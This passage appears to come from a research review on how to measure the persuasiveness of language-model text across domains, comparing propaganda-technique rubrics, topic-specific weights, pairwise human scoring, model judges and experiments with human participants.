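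The Canadian and Polish experiments avoided that problem by randomly telling some models not to use facts and evidence. In Canada, models with the standard prompt raised the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.20 points, compared with 2.46 points for those told to avoid facts.

For Poilievre's Liberal rival, Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, the effect on vote choice did not differ significantly between the standard and no-facts versions. Models told to avoid facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. These differences may account for some of the votes lost where the no-facts version did worse.

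### Emphatic and positive words

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to record what people chose rather than what they said they believed. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader argued for one of the two options. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker picked their option. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time.

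The team then looked for features of the messages that could explain Claude's advantage. One was maximisers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express the highest degree of something. Claude used more of them than people did, and quiz takers were more likely to comply when their persuader used more of them. The team estimates that maximisers account for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage of nearly eight points.

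Of these experiments' results, this one comes closest to supporting a count of emotive or exaggerated wording as a measure of persuasiveness. An annotator could well mark "this is absolutely the only possible answer" as exaggeration. But the support is limited. The program counted words from a list without considering their context, so it would treat "I'm not completely sure" as a sign of conviction. And in a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek V3 used maximisers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

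Liu and colleagues say in their discussion that they found no significant effect of emotional content on persuasion. But in their detailed results, persuaders who used more positive wording achieved higher compliance, even when the team took the other features into account. Claude's wording was no more positive than that of the human persuaders, so positive wording couldn't explain why Claude did better.

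Neither result shows much about propaganda techniques, because the measure scores how negative or positive the wording is. An insult, an appeal to fear and an expression of sympathy for a victim could all get the same negative score. The quiz was also an unusual setting for emotion, since few people care deeply about the answer to a trivia question.

This study also covers repetition, one of the 23 techniques. Another language model found an average of 5.3 repetitive features of syntax or rhetoric in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in the human persuaders'. Claude's initial advantage of about 13 points shrank by about one point per question over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' effectiveness stayed the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may resist a persuader whose tactics they can recognise.

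However, the decline was significant only when Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. Quiz takers were also less likely to follow Claude after a question where they had been confident it was wrong. Learning that Claude was unreliable explains this pattern better than growing tired of its style, which should have made its correct advice less persuasive too.

### Do these results apply to the propaganda list?

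A fair objection is that these experiments didn't test the same things that technique labels cover. The eight cues in the Google DeepMind study don't include loaded language, which makes up between a fifth and a third of the labels in the main news corpora. They also leave out slogans, flag-waving and nearly all the faulty arguments. A score that mostly counts emotive words could predict persuasion even if a count of those eight cues did not.

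The definitions differ even for techniques with the same name. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, an appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger, while the propaganda guidelines also apply the label to justified warnings. People might dismiss an exaggerated threat but act on an accurate one. If so, the negative correlation for fear might not hold under the broader definition.

These are good reasons not to conclude that propaganda techniques don't persuade, but they aren't evidence that the techniques do, and a score needs such evidence before it can replace an experiment. The results for the most similar strategies are not encouraging. Fear and moral appeals were associated with less persuasion, doubt and othering with more, and name-calling was among the strategies that a polite prompt discouraged. These mixed results make it hard to justify giving each label the same weight.

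A second objection is that the propaganda lists come mostly from articles, which readers can't interrupt, while people in these experiments mostly talked to a chatbot. Someone who reads "this heartless plan" in an article may absorb the judgement, but in a chat they can ask what is heartless about it, and the model then needs an argument.

Participants in the election experiments may also have been more alert to tricks than an ordinary reader who expects a news report. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), a site run by the journal's publisher.

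Some evidence suggests that the format matters. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinions by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved them by 3.60 points more. The messages therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of conversations, even though the models couldn't answer questions or add facts in response. The ranking of the eight prompts comes from the conversations, so it could differ for single messages.

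The communication format also seems to matter. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found that AI influenced behaviour more than people did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in two-way communication, such as live chat.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found less difference between kinds of message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, they compared generic messages on controversial American issues with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive ones meant to make people think harder. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. If such different messages have similar effects, there is little variation in persuasiveness for a technique score to predict, and researchers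 would need a large sample to show that even a good score predicts it.

### Varying one technique at a time

The experiments that randomised a strategy, such as moral reframing or the ban on facts, came closest to a direct test. But each instruction left the model free to change the whole conversation. To isolate a technique, researchers would have to keep the claims, evidence and length the same and change only the wording that carries the technique. One group might read that the plan for the Mill Lane clinic "would send patients to a hospital nineteen miles away", and another that "this heartless plan" would do so. Because readers would be assigned to a version at random, a difference in opinion between the groups could not come from the model's tendency to use its strongest language with resistant people.

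This is simple for an adjective but harder for other techniques. An appeal to fear usually adds a claim about what will happen, and a false dilemma changes the argument itself. Researchers could give the comparison group a neutral sentence of the same length, but they would be testing the technique against that particular sentence. They would also need several versions of each technique, since one clumsy appeal to fear could make the whole category seem ineffective.

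Such tests need many participants, because one phrase is unlikely to have a large effect. The usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, is:

people per version = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 after allowing for people's initial views, detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,570 people per version, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 6,280. Testing each of the 23 techniques separately against a plain version would require 24 groups, or nearly 38,000 people, to detect two-point differences for one message on one topic. The 76,977 participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would be enough for two such messages.

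## Does a technique persuade equally well on every topic?

An experiment on one message about the Mill Lane clinic would show whether a technique worked in that message. An evaluator who scores text on many subjects also needs to know whether the technique would work as well on vaccines or pensions, and can't learn this from how often writers use it. Fact-checked health claims appeal to fear far more often than other claims do, but that could be because illness is frightening. Fear may be no better at persuading readers of health claims than readers of other claims. A technique could also be equally common in two domains and persuade people in only one.

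### Fourteen kinds of argument on twelve issues

Most experiments on rhetoric test a technique on a single issue. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, a study that the *American Journal of Political Science* later published, tested 14 kinds of argument, which they call rhetorical elements, on 12 issues in British politics. The issues included fracking, a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow airport. For each issue, they prepared one argument in favour and one against using each element:

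14 elements × 12 issues × 2 sides = 336 arguments

The researchers adapted arguments from parliamentary debates where they could and wrote the rest. In June 2019, 3,317 members of a British survey panel each read four pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair concerned the same issue, and the respondent chose the more persuasive one or said they were about equally persuasive. Half the pairs had one argument for the policy and one against it, and the other half had two arguments on the same side. Each argument appeared in about 79 comparisons.

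To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used a model much like those that rank chess players from their wins and losses. Leaving aside ties, it works like this:

log-odds that argument 1 beats argument 2 = strength of argument 1 − strength of argument 2

strength = popularity of that side of the issue + average for the element + remainder for the individual argument

A technique's average shows how well it works across all 12 issues, and the remainders show how far individual arguments depart from that average.

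The table lists the elements from the strongest average to the weakest. The last column gives the propaganda technique, out of the 23, whose definition is closest to each element.

| Element | How it argues | Closest propaganda technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Reports the view of a named expert body | Appeal to authority |
| Costs and benefits | Weighs what the policy costs or gains | none |
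| National greatness | Appeals to national pride | Flag-waving |
| Side effects | Points to unintended consequences | none |
| Crisis | Says that something is or isn't a crisis | Appeal to fear (partial) |
| Fairness | Calls the policy fair or unfair | Appeal to values |
| Country comparison | Cites experience abroad | none |
| Morality | Calls the policy right or wrong | Appeal to values |
| Common sense | Says the answer is common sense | none |
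| History | Cites Britain's past experience | none |
| Populism | Sets ordinary people against an elite | none |
| Public opinion | Says how many people agree | Appeal to popularity |
| Metaphor | Uses a vivid figure of speech | Loaded language (partial) |
| Ad hominem | Attacks opponents' motives | Questioning the reputation; casting doubt |

Of the 14 elements, only the bottom two, metaphor and ad hominem attacks, were clearly weaker than the rest. Authority ranked first, but the researchers put the probability that it is the strongest at only 53%. The elements that resemble propaganda techniques are spread across the whole ranking, from authority to ad hominem attacks, which is another reason not to give every label the same weight.

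Respondents were judging persuasiveness, and people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore ran a second experiment with 6,600 new people in February 2020. Each person read two opposing paragraphs on an issue, one using the highest-scoring arguments for its side and the other using the lowest-scoring arguments for its side. They then said whether they supported the policy. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher when the strong arguments were in favour than when they were against. Across the 12 issues, larger gaps in the original scores went with larger differences in support.

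This is good evidence that the judgements identify arguments that change stated opinions. But the paragraphs combined several elements, so the second experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Topic or wording?

Individual arguments varied much more in persuasiveness than the averages for the elements. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways but among the least persuasive for extending surveillance powers. An appeal to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking but poorly against expanding Heathrow. Authority had the highest average of any element, but some appeals to it were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Metaphors varied less and tended to do badly on most issues.

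These differences could come from the topic or from the particular text, because the researchers used only one argument per element on each side of an issue. Perhaps foreign examples suit railways, or perhaps that argument was better written. To help separate these explanations, the researchers checked whether an element helped both sides of an issue, as it should if it suits the issue. Across combinations of element and issue, the correlation between the strength of the argument in favour and that of the argument against was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.60.

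On a simple reading, that means a little under half of the variation in strength comes from what the two arguments share, and the rest from the individual texts. The share due to topic is probably smaller, because the model described for this check has no separate term for an element's average strength. Some of the correlation could therefore come from elements such as ad hominem attacks, which tended to do badly on both sides of an issue whatever the topic.

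Audiences also differ in which arguments they find strong. Conservative and Labour voters' judgments of the arguments' strength had a correlation of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for men and women and 0.94 for people with and without degrees. Everyone in this study came from the same national panel and all the issues were political, so it couldn't capture how readers of investment advice differ from readers of vaccine leaflets.

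Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that the rhetorical structure of an argument predicts its persuasiveness "only to a limited extent". They designed each argument to use a single rhetorical element. A typical news article or chatbot reply mixes several, which may strengthen or weaken one another.

### Separating a technique from the rest of the text

Even the averages for the elements may partly reflect other differences between the texts. The researchers randomly assigned arguments to readers, so a difference in how often readers preferred two texts isn't due to who happened to read them. But they could not randomly assign elements to otherwise identical texts. One appeal to authority in the experiment is that the Airports Commission, an independent body, found expanding Heathrow to be the most effective way to increase airport capacity. An appeal to history on the same issue is that most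 large infrastructure projects don't bring much economic growth. Besides using different elements, the two arguments differ in side, specificity and what they claim about the runway.

If appeals to authority tend to be more specific, readers may prefer them for their specificity rather than their authority. Statisticians call this confounding, and it matters for any score that weights techniques. Suppose appeals to authority did well only because they included a precise finding. A language model that wrote "experts agree" without a finding would get the same credit but persuade fewer people. The error would also vary by topic, because there are official reports to quote about airports but perhaps none about whether large shops should close on Boxing Day.

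Blumenau and Lauderdale tested for this by adjusting for seven features of the texts, including length, readability and emotional language. Only length clearly mattered, and longer arguments did somewhat better. There was weak evidence that emotional language helped. The two weakest elements had slightly shorter arguments on average, so the adjustment narrowed the gaps between elements a little.

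Seven features can't cover everything in a text. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed the experiment with a much broader adjustment. They had a language model reproduce each argument and recorded the internal numbers from which it generated the words, 4,096 of them per argument for the smaller Llama model. Since the model can regenerate the argument from these numbers, they must contain all the information in its wording. A neural network then learned how much the rest of the text contributed to readers' choices:

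log-odds that argument 1 beats argument 2 = (technique 1 − technique 2) + (rest of text 1 − rest of text 2)

Authority was still the most persuasive element, and ad hominem attacks significantly reduced persuasiveness. Three language models of very different sizes gave almost identical estimates, and the margins of error were much smaller than in the original analysis. This makes it less likely that the averages come only from length or some other feature that happened to accompany an element.

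The method assumes that a writer could change the technique without changing the argument's other features. That is doubtful for an appeal to authority, since removing the Airports Commission from the argument also removes its findings. The reanalysis also gives each technique a single effect for all 12 issues. Imai and Nakamura had only two arguments for each combination of element and issue, too few to estimate separate effects reliably. Their more precise figure for authority is therefore an average, and an evaluator can't use it to predict how persuasive an appeal to authority would be on a particular topic.

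### Average effects and the next message

Researchers have compared pairs of persuasive messages for decades, such as a story against a plain argument or a strong threat against a weak one. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) brought together meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies of 30 such choices. The studies measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and had 280,591 participants according to Utrecht University's summary of the review, *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*

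For each choice, the review gives the average difference in persuasiveness between the two versions as a correlation, *r*. The median across the 30 choices was about 0.10, or about a fifth of a standard deviation when the two groups are equal in size. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the more persuasive version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56% of the time.

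The value of *r* describes how much a writer gains by choosing one version of a message over the other, which is close to what a technique score is supposed to capture. It can be small even when both versions are very persuasive, if they work about equally well.

Whether that gain is dependable is a separate matter. A meta-analysis usually reports a confidence interval, which shows where the average effect probably lies. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the effect in the next similar study would probably fall. Approximately:

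95% confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × standard error

95% prediction interval = average ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + spread²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. More studies shrink the standard error but not the spread. Suppose a technique has an average effect of 0.10, a standard error of 0.02 and a spread of 0.12. Its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14, so it clearly helps on average. But its prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.34, and if the effects follow a bell curve, the technique would backfire in about one in five new settings.

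The review found this pattern in real data. Differences between versions were statistically significant on average, but the prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. The effects were still small and inconsistent when O'Keefe and Hoeken examined studies grouped by the conditions under which a technique might work. This counts against the usual response that a technique works under the right conditions and that a good theory would specify them.

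Most of the review's examples, such as telling a story or presenting both sides, are not propaganda techniques. The closest is the strength of a threat, which resembles appeal to fear. The studies behind each average differ in wording, audience and method as well as topic, so the review can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from topic alone. But an evaluator applying a weight in a new domain faces all of those differences at once, so the prediction interval is the right guide to how wrong the weight could be.

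Political advertising shows a similar pattern. Hewitt and co-authors (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They used the testing platform's complete archive, which avoids the bias of publishing only striking results. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones worked, and how well they predicted depended on the context.

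### Fifteen dimensions and four datasets

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic score that is close to a technique rubric. It measures 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness, urgency and propaganda, using 55 narrower features, most of which are word lists and simple rules. For some word lists, the feature's score rises with the number of matches per hundred words or word parts and then levels off. Others, including those for loaded language and name-calling, record only whether the text contains a match. Each dimension's score is the average of its feature scores.

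The propaganda dimension includes loaded language, name-calling, whataboutism, straw men, flag-waving, bandwagon and slogans. It relies on vocabulary, so "nation" and "people" count towards flag-waving, "everyone" towards bandwagon and "according to" towards propagandistic appeals to authority. A sentence that accurately reports a clinical trial could therefore add to the score.

Gong and colleagues fitted the 15 dimensions to four existing datasets. Each weight in the table is the change in the log-odds of a persuasive outcome when a dimension rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A weight of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and a weight of −0.12 reduces them by about 11%.

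| Dataset | What counts as persuasive | Logic and cohesion | Evidence | Propaganda | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UKPConvArg1, web debates | Crowd workers find it more convincing than another argument | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| IBM Argument Quality | It has a higher quality rating than another argument | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| ChangeMyView, Reddit | The original poster says it changed their view | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
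| Anthropic persuasion data | The reader's agreement rises by more than one point | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.43 |

The logic and cohesion dimension, which counts connecting words such as "because" and "however", has one of the two largest weights in the web debates and a weight of practically zero in the other three datasets. Even in the debates it may not measure logic, because the other dimensions, including one that contains text length, predict about 93% of its variation there. Crowd workers may therefore partly have preferred longer arguments.

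The datasets record different outcomes. The web-debate and IBM data contain judgements of quality, and nobody checked whether the arguments changed a reader's mind. Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment suggests that such judgements can be a useful guide to persuasion, but it tested this on their own arguments. ChangeMyView relies on the poster's own report of a changed view. Only the Anthropic data compare a reader's agreement before and after reading, and there the propaganda weight is negative. Propagandistic vocabulary may put readers off, but the four datasets also differ in topics, writers and format, so the type of outcome may not explain the negative weight.

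The F1 of 0.43 on the Anthropic data is lower than the 0.49 a program would score by calling every argument persuasive, given that about a third of the cases were persuasive. The version of the index that uses all 55 features also scores 0.43. It flagged 54% of the persuasive cases and about 47% of the others, which is only slightly better than guessing. Its accuracy was 53%, while a program that called nothing persuasive would have been right 67% of the time.

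Weights also varied by topic within the web debates. The propaganda weight was 0.69 for school uniforms, compared with 0.05 for the whole dataset. At 0.69, the odds of winning roughly double with each standard deviation increase in propaganda. Gong and colleagues suggest that social pressure and emotional appeals matter more than logical structure on this topic. The weight for impact, which covers predicted gains and losses, was 0.75 in a debate about whether a bad father is better than none and −0.60 in one about who deserves credit for founding Singapore.

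The figure for school uniforms should be read with caution. With 15 dimensions and 16 topics, there are up to 240 weights, and a few would look striking by chance. If the topic weights came from the same 1,600 pairs as the regression for the whole dataset, each topic had about 100 pairs, and a 95% interval around 0.69 would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.2. The word lists could also count ordinary wording as a technique, since someone who argues that uniforms make everyone look equal is using "everyone" literally.

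All these weights are associations. People who used more evidence may also have argued better in ways the index doesn't measure, and adding a statistic to a weak argument might not make it more persuasive.

### How fixed weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose researchers had solved all these problems and knew the true effect of two techniques on two topics. The numbers below are invented and show how far one use of each technique moves opinion on a 100-point scale.

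| | Vaccines | Trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal to authority | 3 points | 1 point |
| Flag-waving | 0 points | 4 points |

Model A writes articles with four appeals to authority and one instance of flag-waving. Model B's articles have one appeal to authority and three instances of flag-waving. If the effects simply add up, the totals are:

- vaccines: A moves opinion by 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 12 points, and B by 1 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 3
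- trade: A moves opinion by 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8 points, and B by 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 13

With the same articles and labels, an evaluator would rank A first on every topic if the weights came from vaccine experiments, and B first on every topic if they came from trade experiments. Each ranking would be right for the topic its weights came from and wrong for the other.

Averaging the weights across topics gives both techniques a weight of 2, so A scores 10 and B scores 8. These scores are correct if half of the articles are about vaccines. If fewer than about 36% are, B is the more persuasive model overall, but A still scores higher with the average weights. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of topics in the evaluation, which may have little to do with what people ask the models about.

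A skilled persuader causes a further problem by choosing techniques to suit the topic. Suppose model C uses only four appeals to authority when it writes about vaccines and only three instances of flag-waving when it writes about trade. It moves opinion by 12 points on both topics, more than the averages of 10 for A and 8 for B. With a weight of 2 for each use of a technique, C scores 8 on vaccines and 6 on trade, an average of 7. C is the most persuasive of the three models but gets the lowest score, because it leaves out techniques that would have little effect on the topic.

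Blumenau and Lauderdale's averages may also understate how well a technique works when a persuader uses it only where it fits. To compare techniques fairly, they needed an argument using each one for every issue, so the averages include combinations that a politician might never use. They left out personal stories and appeals to freedom because those were too hard to write for all 12 issues.

Separate weights for each topic would correct the ranking of A, B and C. But to estimate them, researchers would need to test readers on every topic, and they want a technique score mainly because such tests are expensive. They would also have to decide how narrowly to define a topic. Fracking and a new runway at Heathrow are both disputes about development and the environment, but the same appeal to national greatness worked against one and did poorly against the other.

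## How else can persuasive text be scored across domains?

A technique score depends on the list of techniques, the detector and the weights, and any of the three can fail when the subject changes. Evaluators can do without the list by asking people or language models which text is more persuasive, or by measuring readers' opinions directly.

### Which of two texts sounds more persuasive?

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, had people compare texts without naming any techniques. They argued that narrow categories are hard for both people and detectors to apply, and that a list of fallacies becomes open-ended when it has to cover many domains. Most people can still say which of two texts sounds more persuasive. Comparing whole texts also means the evaluator doesn't have to decide how to weight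 different techniques, such as insults and appeals to fear.

GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral rewrote short English texts from five sources to sound either more or less persuasive at a similar length. The sources were the 2019 propaganda corpus, clickbait, ChangeMyView, American presidential debates and conversations about donating to charity. For each of the 2,697 pairs, three annotators chose the text with more persuasive language, with no option to declare a tie, and rated the difference as marginal (1), moderate (2) or heavy (3). A pair's score is the average of the three ratings, counted as positive if the annotator chose one text and negative if they chose the other.

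Suppose one version of a sentence about the Mill Lane clinic calls the plan "heartless" and the other doesn't. If one annotator prefers the first version heavily, another moderately and a third marginally, it scores (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2. If two annotators prefer it marginally and the third moderately prefers the second version, the score is (1 + 1 − 2) ÷ 3 = 0. A score near zero can therefore mean that the texts are similar or that the annotators disagree.

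Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, compared with about 0.34 for annotations of the 23 techniques before curators corrected them. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the models had rewritten the texts to create a difference, and Pauli and colleagues had batches redone when two annotators agreed too little.

They then trained a model to predict the score. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions based only on the difference in length reached 0.388. To test the model on new domains, they left each of the five sources out of the training data in turn, and it still predicted scores for the missing source well. By comparison, the news-trained technique detector that Meguellati and colleagues tried on Australian political advertisements did little better than labelling every sentence persuasive.

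That is encouraging, but all five sources contain open attempts to win clicks, votes, donations or arguments. They are more like one another than like a patient leaflet or a pension guide.

Comparing a rewritten text with its original also removes the effect of some conventions that distort technique counts. If both versions of a cancer leaflet call a tumour "aggressive", the word doesn't favour either one. In the equation for measurement invariance, this corrects for much of the baseline but not the slope. A propaganda article leaves less room for stronger language than a bank letter does, so equally skilled rewriting could get different scores. The method also requires a text and its paraphrase, because the scoring model was trained on such pairs. Comparing two articles that different models wrote from scratch would go beyond that training.

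The main limitation is that Pauli and colleagues measured a style of writing without testing whether it changed anyone's mind. The alarmed reply about the blood-pressure tablet would probably score higher for persuasive language than the calm one, even if the calm one convinced more patients.

Judgements of persuasiveness can also differ from the quality of the argument. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) used 192 debates on British politics involving 13 people and nine language model versions. In 9,702 pairwise judgements, crowd workers ranked all nine models above all 13 people. The models did much worse under formal debating rules that determined who had won logically.

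### Language models as judges

A language model can also score persuasive text. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) reviews 30 automated methods that need no human participants. In some, a model rates the text, and in others it simulates a reader and reports whether the reader's opinion has changed.

Models match people fairly well on which text seems more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, somewhat more often than the average rater, who did so about 65% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time, but an individual is harder to match than a majority.

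The results are less consistent for real changes of mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They showed eight models one reply at a time and asked whether it would change the poster's view. Cohen's kappa between the models' answers and the actual outcomes ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Since half the replies had succeeded, this corresponds to an accuracy of only 54% to 59%.

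Their errors went in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted success for about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 for about a third. Models also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by new material. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. If that bias holds elsewhere, a model judge would underrate persuasion in domains where emotion matters most. Agreement was about equally poor whether the post concerned a fact, a value or a policy.

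*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a better result with the same kind of data. Its judge gave higher scores to replies that had changed a poster's view, with a high ROC-AUC (the chance that a successful reply outscores an unsuccessful one). The difference in measures could explain part of the conflict, because a judge can rank replies roughly correctly and still draw the line between success and failure in the wrong place. ChangeMyView is also a noisy test, since each outcome records one person's reaction and another reader might have reacted differently.

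Pohl, Mehta and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 391 people in the UK (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, 2026). Participants gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's profile and initial opinion. The models also ranked how convincing the comments were, and their rankings had almost no correlation with the participants' own (between −0.04 and 0.02). Participants often disagreed with one another, so no single ranking could have matched them all, but the rankings of a model that detected any widely shared preference should still have correlated positively with theirs.

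Moore, Goodman and colleagues found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) that the choice of simulated reader can change which model appears most persuasive. Ordinary prompted models scored about 64 out of 100 for resembling human participants, while a simulator that tracked related beliefs as explicit probabilities scored 81 and real participants scored 80. Another language model gave these ratings, so they need checking against people too.

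### Nine methods and seven winners

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) give the most direct comparison of automated methods. They adapted nine published methods, including the scoring model by Pauli and colleagues, and used each to rank the same 15 language models. The methods put seven different models first. The average rank correlation between the eight methods that gave stable results was only 0.25. It was 0.35 for the ten smaller models and zero for the five most capable ones, although five models are very few for estimating a correlation.

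A low score may reflect unwillingness to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tasks that called for rational persuasion, but refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected a false claim in 64% of the paragraphs that were supposed to defend it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Judge errors seem to explain less than these refusals do. On one task, the judge matched 77% of human verdicts, and a second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order.

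Leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so the tasks themselves also matter. Methods that shared a topic agreed better than those that didn't (0.52 against 0.19), which suggests that a ranking from one domain may not hold in another. But Dementaviciute and colleagues tested 18 ways of grouping eight methods, and none of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

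### Comparing models on people

Experiments with people measure persuasive effect directly. In an early example from 2024, 43.5% of people who read GPT-3's propaganda agreed with its claims, compared with 24.4% of the control group. This showed that a language model could persuade, but the experiment couldn't rank models because all the model-written propaganda came from GPT-3.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower college fees for immigrants living in the United States illegally. Participants chatted with a randomly chosen model or were in a placebo group, most of whom watched an unrelated video. Some participants in the first experiment watched a campaign advertisement instead.

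On immigration, the chats raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. The difference is partly due to format, since the advertisement lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and could answer objections.

The second experiment tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's initial view. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained for their side compared with the placebo group. Half the chats used a plain instruction to persuade, and the others used the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

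| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. On the minimum wage, the six-point gap between them is too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that persuasive ability generalises across issues. Two disputes in American politics are weak evidence for that, and they don't establish whether the same order would hold for medicine or investments.

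The ranking of the four models also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 has the highest persuasiveness estimate with the plain prompt and the lowest with the information prompt, although the margins of error are wide.

Extending experiments like this to more domains would need many participants. The second one needed about 3,100 people per issue, so covering ten domains with one issue each would take about 31,000. The results also go out of date quickly. Chen, Kalla and Le ran the second experiment three months after the first because companies had released new models, and those companies have since released newer ones. The researchers measured opinions right after the chats, but in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

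### Models against human persuaders

Combining existing experiments takes fewer resources than running new ones in every domain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The models could still have persuaded people, because this difference is relative to human persuaders. The GPT-3 propaganda study, one of the seven, found a gain of 19 points over a control group, but the meta-analysis used its comparison between GPT-3's propaganda and human propaganda.

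About 76% of the variation between the studies' 12 results reflected real differences rather than chance. Domain alone did not significantly explain those differences, but when Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the format, models' persuasiveness relative to people's was 0.22 standard deviations lower in politics than in health.

That estimate is fragile, as the researchers caution, because the analysis estimates six parameters from only 12 results. The domains also differ in format. All four health results come from single messages, while four of the six political ones come from conversations. Two of the health results measure how effective people thought a vaccination message was, which is closer to the judgements Pauli and colleagues collected than to a measure of whether people changed their minds. The meta-analysis therefore can't establish how persuasiveness varies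 by domain.

Newer evidence has superseded its average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that models changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Models outperformed people on all ten British policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In a separate test, a model raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

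Much of the models' advantage came from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Adjusting for length, by counting techniques per sentence or comparing texts of equal length, would remove part of what made the models persuasive in conversation.

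### The four approaches side by side

| Approach | What it measures | Cost | Use in a new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technique rubric | How often listed techniques occur | Expert labelling at first, then little per text | Needs new labels and a baseline for ordinary writing |
| Pairwise scoring | Which version sounds more persuasive | About 8,000 human judgements for training, then little per text | Worked on unseen sources of public persuasion; untested on medical or financial advice |
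| Model judge | A model's rating or a simulated reader's reaction | Little per text | Easy to run, but needs checking against readers in that domain |
| Experiment with people | Change in belief or behaviour | Often thousands of participants per issue | Needs new participants and a comparable control group |

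## How would a usable technique rubric be built?

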